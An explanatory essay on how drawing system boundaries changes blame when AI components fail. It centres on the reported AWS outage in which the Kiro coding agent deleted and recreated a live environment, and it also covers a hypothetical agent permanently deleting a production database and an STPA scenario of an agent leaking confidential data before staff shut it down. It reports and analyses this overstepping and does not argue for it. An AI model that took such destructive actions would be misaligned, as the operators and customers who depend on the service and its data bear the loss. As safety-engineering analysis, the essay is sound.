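# How drawing system boundaries shapes blame when AI components fail together

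## What a system boundary is, and how one outage got two verdicts

A system boundary is the line an analyst draws between a system and its environment, which is everything outside the line that can still affect the outcome. Engineers draw one whenever they study a machine, but its placement is unusually open for an AI product, which includes a trained model, the software around it, the permissions somebody granted that software, and the people who supervise it more or less closely. When several of these go wrong together, "the AI failed" can be true under one boundary and false under another, even if everyone agrees on what happened.

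### The outage and its labels

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer stopped working in one of the two mainland China regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Cost Explorer is a tool with which customers track their cloud spending. The Financial Times broke the story on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. By its account, which The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays at length, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted about 13 hours. ("Environment" here is software jargon for the running setup a service depends on. It has nothing to do with the environment outside a system boundary.)

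The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. It said the engineers did not need a second person's approval before making changes, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The error was in the configuration of a role, a named bundle of permissions that a person or program takes on. Amazon added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. This is in effect a counterfactual test of whether the outage could still have occurred without the AI. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, and that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

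TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon's rebuttal neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. A column published on 24 February, *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), reported that AWS had since confirmed it and quoted a spokesperson on the engineer's mistake: "They thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had." If the column is right, the two sides agree on nearly all the physical events.

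The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms involving AI, added the outage in April 2026. *Incident 1442* (2026) includes both accounts in its written description, but its labels reflect only one. A program, not an editor, assigned the labels from a taxonomy of AI risks. It entered "AI" as the entity "presented as the main cause of the risk" and filed the outage under lack of capability or robustness. That first field records how the cause was presented. Four of the five reports attached to the record have headlines that attribute the outage to the AI tool, and the fifth is Amazon's rebuttal, so the label is closer to a summary of the coverage than to a finding about the cause.

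The same record lists two implicated AI systems, Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer. Cost Explorer is the service that broke, and nobody has claimed it played any part in the deletion. The record also names it among the parties that developed and deployed an AI system, although it is a billing dashboard. This looks like a data entry error, but it's a revealing one because it puts the damaged service inside the boundary of the AI that damaged it.

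A second catalogue, the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), blames Kiro more strongly. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) classes the outage as an AI incident, citing the "AI system's malfunction directly causing operational harm". That rationale is itself AI-generated, and the page carries a warning that its content is not the OECD's official view. The entry also describes Kiro as making "unauthorized changes", which matches neither side's account, because the newspaper reported that engineers allowed the changes and Amazon said the role permitted them.

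### Amazon's statements about a second incident

Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that December was the second time in a few months that an AI tool had been involved in an outage. Three of them said the earlier case involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. Amazon first said that both cases were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". AWS then sent The Decoder a statement about safeguards it had added "following these events", in the plural. In its rebuttal of 20 February, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS.

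All of this is consistent if a second event did happen, but in another part of the company, and nothing in the statements rules that out. On this reading, "entirely false" applies to the word "AWS", and the denial depends on a boundary drawn between two divisions of one firm.

### Where each verdict puts the line

According to the reports, someone first configured a role with more permissions than intended. An engineer then used that role, apparently without knowing how much access it gave, and set Kiro to work. Kiro acted with the role's permissions without needing a second person's approval, and the environment running Cost Explorer went down.

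Amazon's verdict follows if the system is Kiro as the company ships it, with its default settings. The role is then part of the environment, and the fault was outside the system. Nothing inside the boundary malfunctioned, because Kiro used permissions it really had. The database's label follows if the system is Kiro as it ran that day, including its permissions. A coding agent that deletes a live service while fixing it has failed by any ordinary standard, whoever gave it the access.

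Both verdicts fit the events, but each is incomplete. The misconfigured role explains why a deletion was possible but not why it was the step taken, while blaming AI leaves out why the deletion was possible. Amazon's account also omits whether a person saw the command before it ran. That depends on Kiro's authorisation setting, which is separate from the role that determines which commands will succeed, so a fault in one doesn't imply a fault in the other. Either the engineer approved a request from Kiro or somebody had configured Kiro not to ask. According to *What really caused that AWS outage in December?*, AWS would not clarify what was asked and how the engineer replied. Those details would probably help more than any other single fact in judging how much of the outage was the user's responsibility.

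### Terms

A *system* is a set of parts that an analyst treats as one whole for an inquiry. A *component* is any part inside the system's boundary that the analyst treats as one unit, whether software, hardware, a person or an organisation. In the Cost Explorer outage in China, the engineer and the team that set up the role can each be a component or part of the environment, depending on where the analyst draws the boundary.

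An *interface* is a point where components, or a system and its environment, exchange commands, information or permissions. The outage involved at least two interfaces, the prompt where Kiro requests authorisation and the check where AWS accepts or refuses a command. Faults at an interface are hard to assign to one side. The engineer believed the role had narrow permissions, but the access controls gave it broad ones, so the error lay in the mismatch.

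An *AI model* is the trained parameters and the architecture that uses them. An *AI system* is the model plus the parts that make it usable, such as interfaces, prompts, filters and tools. Legal texts differ on where the model ends and the system begins. A *harness* is the software that runs a model as an agent, giving it tools, memory and permissions. Kiro is largely harness. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes how his team at Kiro passes requests from several front ends to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others. That was in August 2026, and the models may have been different eight months earlier. Still, "Kiro deleted the environment" doesn't identify which model produced the command or what instructions the harness gave it.

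The same post shows how much depends on the harness. Somarouthu's team uses an agent to diagnose alarms at night, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. The team can require approval for the rest, so a model that proposed deleting a live environment would trigger an approval request instead of causing an outage.

With these terms the December events support at least four verdicts.

| Boundary drawn around | Left in the environment | Verdict on the outage |
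|---|---|---|
| The AI model | Harness, role, engineer, approval rule | Open, since the model's instructions are not public |
| Kiro as shipped | Role, engineer, approval rule | User error |
| Kiro as it ran, with the role's permissions | Engineer, approval rule | AI failure |
| AWS's whole procedure for changing live services | Customers, other divisions of Amazon | Failure of the procedure |

Few people have argued for the last row, though one outside engineer came close. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, "AI or not".

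An *incident* is an event that caused harm, and a *near miss* is one that could have caused harm but didn't. Definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. If the engineer had read a request to delete the environment and refused it, the same misconfigured role and the same proposal from Kiro would have led only to a near miss. If the second event disrupted only Amazon's own staff, an analyst who counts internal disruption as harm would call it an incident, but one who counts only harm to customers may not.

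How large the harm appears also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Amazon described the outage as affecting one service in one of its 39 regions. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objected that it had hit Cost Explorer for an entire partition, a separately run section of AWS that here covers mainland China. AWS's own figure of one region out of two falls between these. All three descriptions cover the same 13-hour outage but measure it against different totals.

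### Four questions in the word "blame"

"Who is to blame?" can mean what caused the harm, who was responsible for preventing it, who deserves censure, or who is legally liable, and these questions can have different answers.

A *cause* is a fact that made a difference to the outcome. In December, the role, the missing second approval and Kiro's choice of action all appear to have made a difference, so naming one as a cause does not rule out the others.

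*Responsibility* concerns whose job it was to prevent the harm. AWS told The Stack that "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take". Inside Amazon, this divides the work among colleagues, since the engineer, the people who set up the role and the people who built Kiro all work for Amazon. But Amazon also sells Kiro, and when a paying customer uses it, the duty by AWS's account falls on a different company from the one that made the tool.

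*Censure* depends on what people knew and could reasonably have done. An engineer who was honestly mistaken about a role deserves less of it than one who knew the risk and went ahead. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", and if that is correct, some of the censure belongs to whoever could have foreseen them and had the authority to act. Quinn censures only management, which he accuses of putting its AI's reputation ahead of its engineers'. His piece is polemic and proves nothing about the cause, but one can accept Amazon's causal account in full and still think the company treated its staff badly.

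*Liability* is a legal obligation to compensate or to accept a penalty. Where the law imposes strict liability, a firm can be liable even if it wasn't careless. Carelessness also doesn't always make a firm liable, since the mistake may have harmed nobody. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, so liability was hardly an issue in this case.

### What depends on the label

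The choice of system boundary most directly distorts incident statistics. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported on a run of outages at Amazon's retail site. According to Fortune's summary of that report (2026), an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI". A boundary that included the tool would make the wrong advice a wrong output of the system, but Amazon drew the line between the advice and the engineer who followed it.

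A count based on Amazon's stated causes would therefore include no AI failures from two outages in which Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved. Amazon also claims, according to Techzine, that there is no evidence that errors are more common with AI tools. Such evidence can only come from records that note when a tool was in use. If those records omit the tool whenever the verdict is "user error", they could not show a difference even if there was one.

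Repairs also tend to follow the verdict. After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, the repairs one would expect after a user's mistake. The Decoder thought these safeguards fit poorly with Amazon's explanation. That inference is weak, because a second reviewer would catch a bad command from either a person or an agent. The Stack made the more relevant observation that AWS had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A verdict of AI failure would have pointed to other repairs, such as giving agents narrower permissions than the people who run them. Both boundaries leave out Amazon's target of having 80% of its developers use AI for coding every week, so neither verdict addresses it.

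Legal duties can depend on the same choice. A reporting rule may use an *involvement test*, which applies when an AI system took part in the events, whoever was at fault, or a *fault test*, which applies only when the AI system malfunctioned or caused the harm. By Amazon's account of the December outage, in which it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", the outage would meet the involvement test but not the fault test. Under a fault test, the company filing the report also gets the first say on where the system ends, and a company that sells the tool has an interest in drawing the boundary narrowly around it.

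## How safety engineers draw the boundary

Amazon's account of the Cost Explorer outage assumes that an accident requires a fault, so if Kiro worked as designed, the fault was somebody else's. Leveson (2011), a safety engineer at MIT, rejects that assumption in *Engineering a Safer World*, arguing that accidents come from inadequate control. To be safe, a system has to stay within certain limits, such as a maximum pressure or a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when nothing and nobody keeps it there. A broken part can cause that loss of control, but so can interactions between parts that all work.

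In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) presents STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) as an extension of an older view, in which engineers tried to stop components from failing or put barriers between one failure and the next. Her main reason for extending it is software, which doesn't wear out as a valve does. Software usually contributes to an accident by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

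*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the legs unfolded during the descent, sensors in the footpads registered a vibration within their design limits and signalled touchdown to the computer, as required. The computer shut down the descent engines, as specified, and the lander hit the surface at about 50 mph. Thomas describes this as a problem in a control loop. A *controller* (the computer) sends commands to a *controlled process* (the engines) and uses *feedback* to update its *process model*, its internal picture of the current state. The touchdown signal was false feedback, so the computer's process model wrongly showed the lander on the ground. The same scheme covers people, whose process model is what they believe about the system. In the Cost Explorer outage, the engineer's process model was wrong about how much the role permitted.

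### Hazards, losses and the wind

A *loss* in this literature is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, from a death to a damaged reputation. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. Leveson writes the relation as a formula:

Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)

The definition of a hazard doesn't mention failure, because a part can fail without creating a hazard and a hazard can arise without any failure. It also excludes states the system must be in to do its job. For example, any aircraft in flight could crash, but an air traffic system has to let aircraft fly, so the hazard is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation.

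A system is an abstraction, so whoever defines it can draw its boundary anywhere. Because hazards lie inside the boundary and environmental conditions lie outside it, moving the boundary changes what counts as a hazard. Leveson makes this point in section 7.2.1 of her book, where she calls defining the hazards "an arbitrary but important step".

Her practical rule, the *control rule*, is that the boundary should include the conditions related to the accident over which the system's designer has some control. If we expect designers to eliminate hazards, those hazards must be things they can change.

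Leveson uses the example of a chemical plant. A release of toxic chemicals kills people only if they are close enough and the wind carries the chemicals towards them. The plant's designers can't control the wind, and they usually can't control where people live. Towns tend to grow towards once-isolated plants because people want to live near their jobs or because the land is cheap. Leveson therefore draws the boundary around the plant and defines the hazard as an uncontrolled release rather than deaths among the neighbours. If the wind blows the chemicals away from the town, the hazard has still occurred, although there is no loss. The designers can't excuse the release by pointing out that the wind usually blows away from the town, because the definition assumes the worst case.

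An automatic door shows why the analyst must also know the system's surroundings. Considered alone, the door's obvious hazard is closing on someone. In a building that may catch fire, failing to open is also a hazard, so the door should open whenever anyone requests it. On a moving train, opening on request is dangerous. An engineer who examined only the door would miss this difference, which is why Leveson treats safety as a property of systems rather than components. Similarly, a command to delete a database may be routine on a test copy but disastrous on the live one.

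### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe it in a handbook for practitioners, who can start using STPA before a detailed design exists.

The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, where the system boundary lies and which system states are hazards. Leveson and Thomas repeat the control rule here, using a nuclear plant as the example instead of a chemical plant. They recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, each describing a state of the whole system. "Brake failure" and "operator is distracted" are possible causes of a hazard rather than hazards, and an analyst who lists causes this early may overlook others. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as that aircraft must keep the minimum separation.

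The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback they receive. Controllers sit above the things they control, and arrows show commands going down and feedback coming up. The diagram includes people, software and organisations. An arrow means only that a channel exists. A pilot, for example, may disobey an instruction or never hear it. Drawing the diagram alone can reveal problems, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component.

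In the third step the analyst goes through every command in the diagram and looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands, or missing commands, that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four ways for a control action to be unsafe:

1. The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires.
2. The controller gives a command that creates a hazard.
3. The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
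4. The controller stops a continuous command too soon or continues it for too long.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the four categories of unsafe action with an aircraft's automatic brakes, which might fail to engage on landing, engage during a normal takeoff, engage too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed down. They say the categories are provably complete. A full entry names the controller, the type of unsafe action, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The context has to be the actual situation, not what the controller took it to be. "The brakes engage during takeoff" is a proper entry, but adding "because the computer wrongly registers a landing" would mix in a cause. The analyst also has to keep an entry on the list even if a safeguard exists elsewhere, such as a pilot who could override the brakes, because the safeguard may not work when it is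 needed.

In the fourth step, the analyst identifies causes by writing *loss scenarios*. Some explain why a controller might act unsafely, for example because of false feedback, poor requirements or a broken component. Others explain why a safe command might not take effect. The analyst considers human mistakes and faulty parts at this step, after settling what must not happen, whereas an inquiry that begins with a suspect works in the opposite order.

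Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. But both develop and teach STPA, and in 2026 Leveson writes more modestly that scientific evaluations and comparisons "are beginning".

### CAST, and what it does with blame

According to Thomas, STPA is for finding inadequate control in a design, while Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is for finding all the causes of a loss that has already happened. In Leveson's description of CAST, the investigator starts with the events just before the loss, defines the system and the hazards, documents the control structure, and then works upwards from the physical process to the higher levels of control. If a company has already done an STPA, its investigators can reuse the control structure from it.

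CAST investigators try not to blame individuals. They look for why unsafe actions seemed reasonable at the time, according to the summary of a 2024 analysis in MIT's list of publications on the method. That analysis, of a medical incident involving laboratory data, found causes ranging from poor coordination between departments to economic pressure and weak regulation. It produced dozens of recommendations beyond the changes already made after the first investigation. Leveson's rationale, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, is that the most effective accident models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved.

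Leveson's discussion of an airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how much the wording of a cause can matter. The official causes all cited pilot error. One was that the crew failed to go back to basic radio navigation when computer-assisted navigation became confusing and overloaded them. Leveson suggests that it would have been more useful to say that the navigation system confused and overloaded the crew, because this describes the same events but gives the manufacturer something to fix.

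A CAST report can avoid blame and still name those who made unsafe decisions. A 2025 study listed by MIT analysed a hypothetical helicopter accident, closely based on a real incident, and found unsafe decisions by the flight crew, the operator, the manufacturer and the US aviation regulator. CAST therefore helps identify cause and responsibility, but deciding censure and liability requires another method.

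### One deleted database, three boundaries

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a failed update to its customer database. The model generates a command to delete the live production database so that it can build a new one. The agent's credentials allow the deletion, and the company has no separate backup, so the records are permanently lost. This hypothetical case resembles the December outage but has a worse outcome.

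The loss is the same wherever the analyst draws the boundary. The rest of the analysis changes.

| Boundary drawn around | Hazard | Unsafe control action | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's output would destroy live data that the task doesn't require it to destroy | The model gives a delete command when the target holds live customer records | The model's developer trains and tests the model to prefer reversible repairs and to ask before deleting data |
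| The agent and its permissions | A delete command can reach the production database without a person's approval | The harness doesn't request approval when the model proposes deleting a live database | Whoever runs the agent gives it credentials that can't delete databases, and a person carries out any deletion that is really needed |
| The company | The only copy of the customer records is one that an agent can delete | Managers give the agent access to production before a separate backup exists | The company keeps a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach, and withholds access until it has tested a recovery |

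With the boundary around the model, the credentials and the missing backup are part of the environment. A good backup would have made the model's command much less harmful, but the command still counts as unsafe because the analyst has to assume the worst case for the environment, which is what occurred here. This boundary leaves little to analyse. An STPA needs at least one controller, one command and one controlled process, and the controlled process here, the database, is outside the boundary. The analyst can describe the bad command but has to extend the boundary to the developer's training and testing to say much about why the model produced it.

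The boundary around the agent and its permissions includes the harness and the credentials. A hazard has to be a state that the system should never be in, so "the agent can change production data" doesn't qualify if changing production data is the agent's job. In one plausible loss scenario, the harness requires approval only for listed commands, and nobody listed this one. In another, an engineer issued broad credentials for an earlier job and never withdrew them, which would be an unsafe action of the fourth type, a permission that lasted too long. The recommendation from this boundary works even if the model never improves.

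If the analyst draws the boundary around the company, they can ask why nobody noticed that the backup was missing. Perhaps managers thought the hosting service's automatic copies were separate, when deleting the database also deleted them. Nobody had ever tried to restore the data, so the managers got no feedback that could have corrected their mistake. This is a failure of control by managers who may never have seen the agent.

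Each of the three recommendations would have prevented the permanent loss of the records, but with only the third in place, the agent would still have deleted the database, and customers would have had no service while the company restored it. The widest boundary gives the company the most ways to act, but an analyst who considers only the backup may leave the company running an agent that deletes databases.

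The control rule sets a boundary for each designer, not a single correct boundary for the accident. The model's developer can't make backups for a customer it has never met, so it has to treat the missing backup as part of the environment. The company can buy a backup. It probably can't retrain the model, but it can choose a different one. The three recommendations therefore go to different parties and don't compete, and STPA doesn't assign a percentage to anyone's contribution.

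Even with a narrow boundary, Amazon's verdict of "user error" requires the premise that a system is at fault only if it malfunctions. An analyst applying STPA to Kiro as shipped would treat an overly broad role as part of the worst-case environment, and would list the deletion of a live service as an unsafe control action whether or not the role allowed it. The analyst would also count Kiro's default of asking for authorisation as a safeguard, and would have to ask how it might fail.

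### What changed when researchers applied STPA to AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The first system, from the Netherlands, uses linear regression to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second, from Canada, uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to set insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human in the loop. The third case covers text-to-image platforms in general, which some artists use to make storyboards. The information behind the analyses varied a lot. The lead author relied on one preliminary meeting and a published paper for the sepsis system, eight months of monthly meetings with two researchers for the insulin system, and eight interviews and a workshop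 with 15 participants for the image platforms.

The researchers drew three boundaries for each system, around processes such as collecting data, building the model and using the product. They avoided a boundary around the model alone because of the control rule. Developers could choose the data and the design, but people on the projects repeatedly said that they had little insight into or control over what a model learns. This supports the doubt about the first row of the table above, that a boundary around the model contains the behaviour people worry about but few of the means of changing it.

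The boundary around use was easier to draw for the insulin algorithm than for the image platforms, because the algorithm makes the dosing decisions and so clearly had control during operation. For the image platforms, "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. Rismani and colleagues narrowed it to producing and publishing a particular output, where people write the prompt, set the safety filter and decide to publish.

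The other steps needed different amounts of adaptation:

- The list of losses grew. Besides injury and death, it included performance losses such as wasted time, and social ones such as loss of privacy, creativity or diversity.
- Components did not keep a fixed place in the control structure. The sepsis warning is a piece of advice if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to use it, the software in effect becomes a controller. A change in hospital policy can thus alter the control structure without any change to the code.
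- The search for unsafe control actions needed little modification, although social context often mattered more than technical timing.
- The loss scenarios included a new type, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than the safeguards change. A boundary that was sensible at release can therefore go out of date.

The most useful result for the question of blame is a scenario in which a doctor misdiagnoses a baby after a misleading alert. An audit of the warning model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, even though the harm came from an imperfect alert combined with a doctor who trusted or misread it. An analyst can trace the scenario back through the control structure to ask whether the problem began with the data, the training, the doctor's understanding of the tool, or several of these.

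The study shows that people can carry out STPA on AI systems, but not that doing so prevents harm or that two teams would draw the same boundaries. The lead author did the analyses and the co-authors reviewed them, but they didn't run another method on the same systems for comparison. None of the three cases involved an AI agent that could take actions such as deleting a database.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, did analyse an agent, and drew a much wider boundary. His system is an entire AI company, including its developers, auditors, monitoring software and an agent that helps with research, but it excludes the internet. He listed 18 hazards and analysed one further, in which the agent sends confidential data to outsiders.

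The causes he identified were technical, human, operational and organisational. In one scenario, staff detect a problem but delay shutting the agent down, because managers want to finish an urgent project and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. The delay involves no machine malfunction. An analyst who had drawn the boundary around the agent would have had nowhere to record the delay and would have reported only what the agent did.

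Mylius worked from a published scenario rather than a real company's operations, and he recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. He also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The six losses he lists, such as lost intellectual property, fines and damage to reputation, all fall on the company. He notes that a full analysis might add other stakeholders' losses, for example to national security. Without those losses, even a boundary as wide as a whole company leaves out harm to everyone else, because the analyst looks only for hazards that lead to a listed loss.

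Companies may decide whether to use the method based on how much work it takes. Mylius cites a Google pilot on service reliability, not AI, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google says that doing the analysis in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Leaving out what a firm chose not to control

The control rule looks easy to abuse when a firm applies it to its own accident. A firm that never set up backups could say it had no control over them, place them in the environment and answer only for the agent's permissions. Under this rule, a firm that takes charge of less has a smaller system and so fewer hazards to acknowledge.

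Leveson holds designers responsible for the factors that they have "the ability to control", which include things they could have controlled but didn't. Thomas lists four conditions for control: a goal, a means of affecting the system, a way of observing its state, and a model of it. The company in the invented case had the means, since it could have paid for a backup at any time. It lacked the goal, or perhaps a way of observing the system's state, but it could have supplied both. Neglect usually follows this pattern, so the boundary should depend on whether a company had the means to affect the system.

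The changes a firm makes after an accident are good evidence of what it could have changed before. AWS made peer review mandatory for production access after the December outage, so the approval rule was already within its control. Amazon set the target for developers' weekly use of AI, so it controlled that too. The control rule therefore puts both inside any boundary drawn for Amazon as a whole, though this doesn't mean that anyone deserves blame.

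A firm can also give up control by renting an agent under a contract that gives it no say over the prompts or the model. Suppose the vendor leaves permissions to the customer, and the model's developer leaves both prompts and permissions to the vendor. Each party may then honestly draw its boundary around what it controls, and a hazard that arises from the combination may fall outside all three boundaries.

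Leveson answers that every system is part of a larger one, which somebody should analyse first. She means the *sociotechnical system*, which includes people, organisations and laws as well as machines. For the chemical plant, this includes zoning laws that keep houses away, evacuation plans and medical treatment, which government mostly controls rather than the plant's designers. Those responsible for the larger system set requirements that the designers of its parts have to meet. Responsibilities can also overlap, since a regulator and a plant's designers may both have duties concerning the same chemical release.

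She adds that designers have a duty to people outside their boundary. The plant's designers don't run the emergency services, but they have to give those services the information they need to prepare. By the same reasoning, a model's developer that can't back up a customer's data could still have a duty to warn that the model sometimes deletes data.

She argues for starting with the larger system partly because of cost. A hazard in a spacecraft launch might be controllable through the spacecraft, the launch site, the procedures or some combination, and engineers who consider only the spacecraft may have to accept worse compromises. This argument should persuade an engineer who has drawn a small boundary out of habit, but it is less likely to persuade a firm that benefits from one, because the savings may go to somebody else. Starting with the larger system also requires someone with authority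 over all the parts. A local government has authority over a chemical plant, but a model developer, an agent vendor and their customer may have only contracts between them.

STPA offers only a little protection against a self-serving boundary. Rismani and colleagues concede that analysts can leave out social or technical elements, and they suggest having several different analysts do the work and comparing the results. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to document their assumptions, including any losses they deliberately exclude. If analysts also documented the components they excluded, outsiders could at least challenge those choices. For example, a company would find it hard to defend a written statement that it left backups outside the system because it had none.

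## Accidents in which no single component failed

The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its sensors and its computer met their specifications. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, had been studying accidents of this kind since the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) argues that in some systems small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, however hard people try to prevent it. By "normal" he means that such accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent.

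### Perrow's levels and his two kinds of accident

Perrow divides a system into four levels. A *part* is the smallest thing worth naming in an inquiry, such as a valve. Related parts form a *unit*, such as a steam generator, and several units form a *subsystem*, such as a power station's secondary cooling circuit. The subsystems together make up the *system*, here the whole station. If the damage stays within a part or a unit, Perrow calls the event an *incident*, even if the station has to stop. It becomes an *accident* when the damage reaches a subsystem or the whole system and disrupts its output. The AI incident catalogues, by contrast, use "incident" for harmful events of any size.

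Perrow then sorts accidents by how their failures connect. In a *component failure accident*, one or more components fail and the consequences follow a path that the designers foresaw. In a *system accident*, several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of his book, distinguishes the two only by whether the interaction was anticipated, so an accident with five failures can still be a component failure accident. Perrow counts as components design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment, the last of which a system boundary normally leaves out.

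*Interactive complexity*, one of two properties that make a system prone to system accidents, is the potential for parts to affect each other in unplanned or invisible ways. Perrow's example is a tanker on the Mississippi that grazed a submerged wreck. The wreck happened to gash the hull where an oil tank met the pump room, so oil seeped into the pump room and then into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The tank and the engine were close together, though nobody had designed a connection between them.

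*Tight coupling* means that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. The process can't be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack in staff or supplies. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails the cause is usually easy to find. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can replace an absent teacher. Perrow's theory is about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants.

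### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island had two water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat away from the core under high pressure and passed it to the secondary circuit, where water boiled and drove the turbine. *Book Review*, a guide to Perrow's book for an Ohio University course, describes four failures at Unit 2 on 28 March 1979:

1. Two pumps in the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from some seals and caused a false control signal. The circuit no longer took heat from the core.
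2. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves in front of them closed two days earlier. An operator checked that the pumps were running, which they were. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown the closed valves.
3. Pressure rose in the primary circuit and a relief valve opened, as it should. It then stuck open and let coolant escape for 140 minutes.
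4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact it showed only that the valve had been told to close.

All four failures were affecting the plant within the first 13 seconds. High-pressure pumps then began forcing cold water into the core. The operators had to watch the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to absorb shocks in the pipes. When it appeared to be filling with water, they followed standard procedure and cut back the flow from the pumps. But the core was losing water through a valve they believed was closed, and more than half of the core melted.

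Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* says that three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before and that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, drew the boundary differently. Two months after the accident, it acknowledged only one equipment failure, the relief valve, and gave the operators' response as the actual cause. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow (1981) calls this the "discrete accident" label and says managers like it because they can repair a discrete fault without questioning the rest of the plant.

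His article also gives good evidence that somebody had anticipated the interaction. In September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve failed and the operators cut back the same kind of pump. The plant was running at about 9% of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox investigated and urged the company to warn other plants, but his memo was still circulating internally when the Three Mile Island reactor melted down. An engineer at another utility had separately described the mechanism in a report that reached the regulator in November 1977.

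Perrow argues that warnings stand out only in retrospect. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and no operator could have remembered them all. This is a good defence of the operators but a weaker one of the manufacturer, whose own engineers had singled out this warning and kept asking about it.

### Two computers waiting for each other

Perrow counts the misleading light as one of the four failures, but the light worked as it was wired. It failed only if its function was to show the valve's position, so even the number of failures depends on how an analyst describes the components. Ladkin (1999), who analyses aviation accidents, argues that interaction failures in general depend on the analyst's description in this way.

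Two of the Airbus A320's seven flight control computers, ELAC 1 and ELAC 2, control the elevators and ailerons. Ladkin supposes a fault in the channel between them that leaves each waiting for a message from the other. Neither sends anything, so both wait forever. In this state, which programmers call deadlock, the two computers have failed as a pair although neither has failed individually.

An analyst who lists the two computers separately will record an *interaction failure*, in which the whole fails although every listed component met its specification. If the analyst lists the pair as one component, the same event is a failure of that component, and if the analyst lists the channel, it is a failure of the channel. Ladkin concludes that reclassifying the parts can stop a failure from being an interaction failure.

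He supports this with an example from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in which two boxes each send a zero if they receive one and otherwise send nothing. If each box's output is connected to the other's input, the boxes may pass zeros to each other or stay silent, and their specifications don't determine which. If input is connected to input and output to output, neither box can receive anything, so the system must stay silent. These are two different systems made from the same boxes, so a description of either has to include the interface as well as the boxes.

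A list of components is incomplete if the whole system misses its specification but nothing on the list has failed. If the system meets its specification and the result is still bad, the fault lies in the specification, which Ladkin argues is itself a component. A finding of interaction failure is therefore provisional, because a longer list would include the particular interface or rule that failed.

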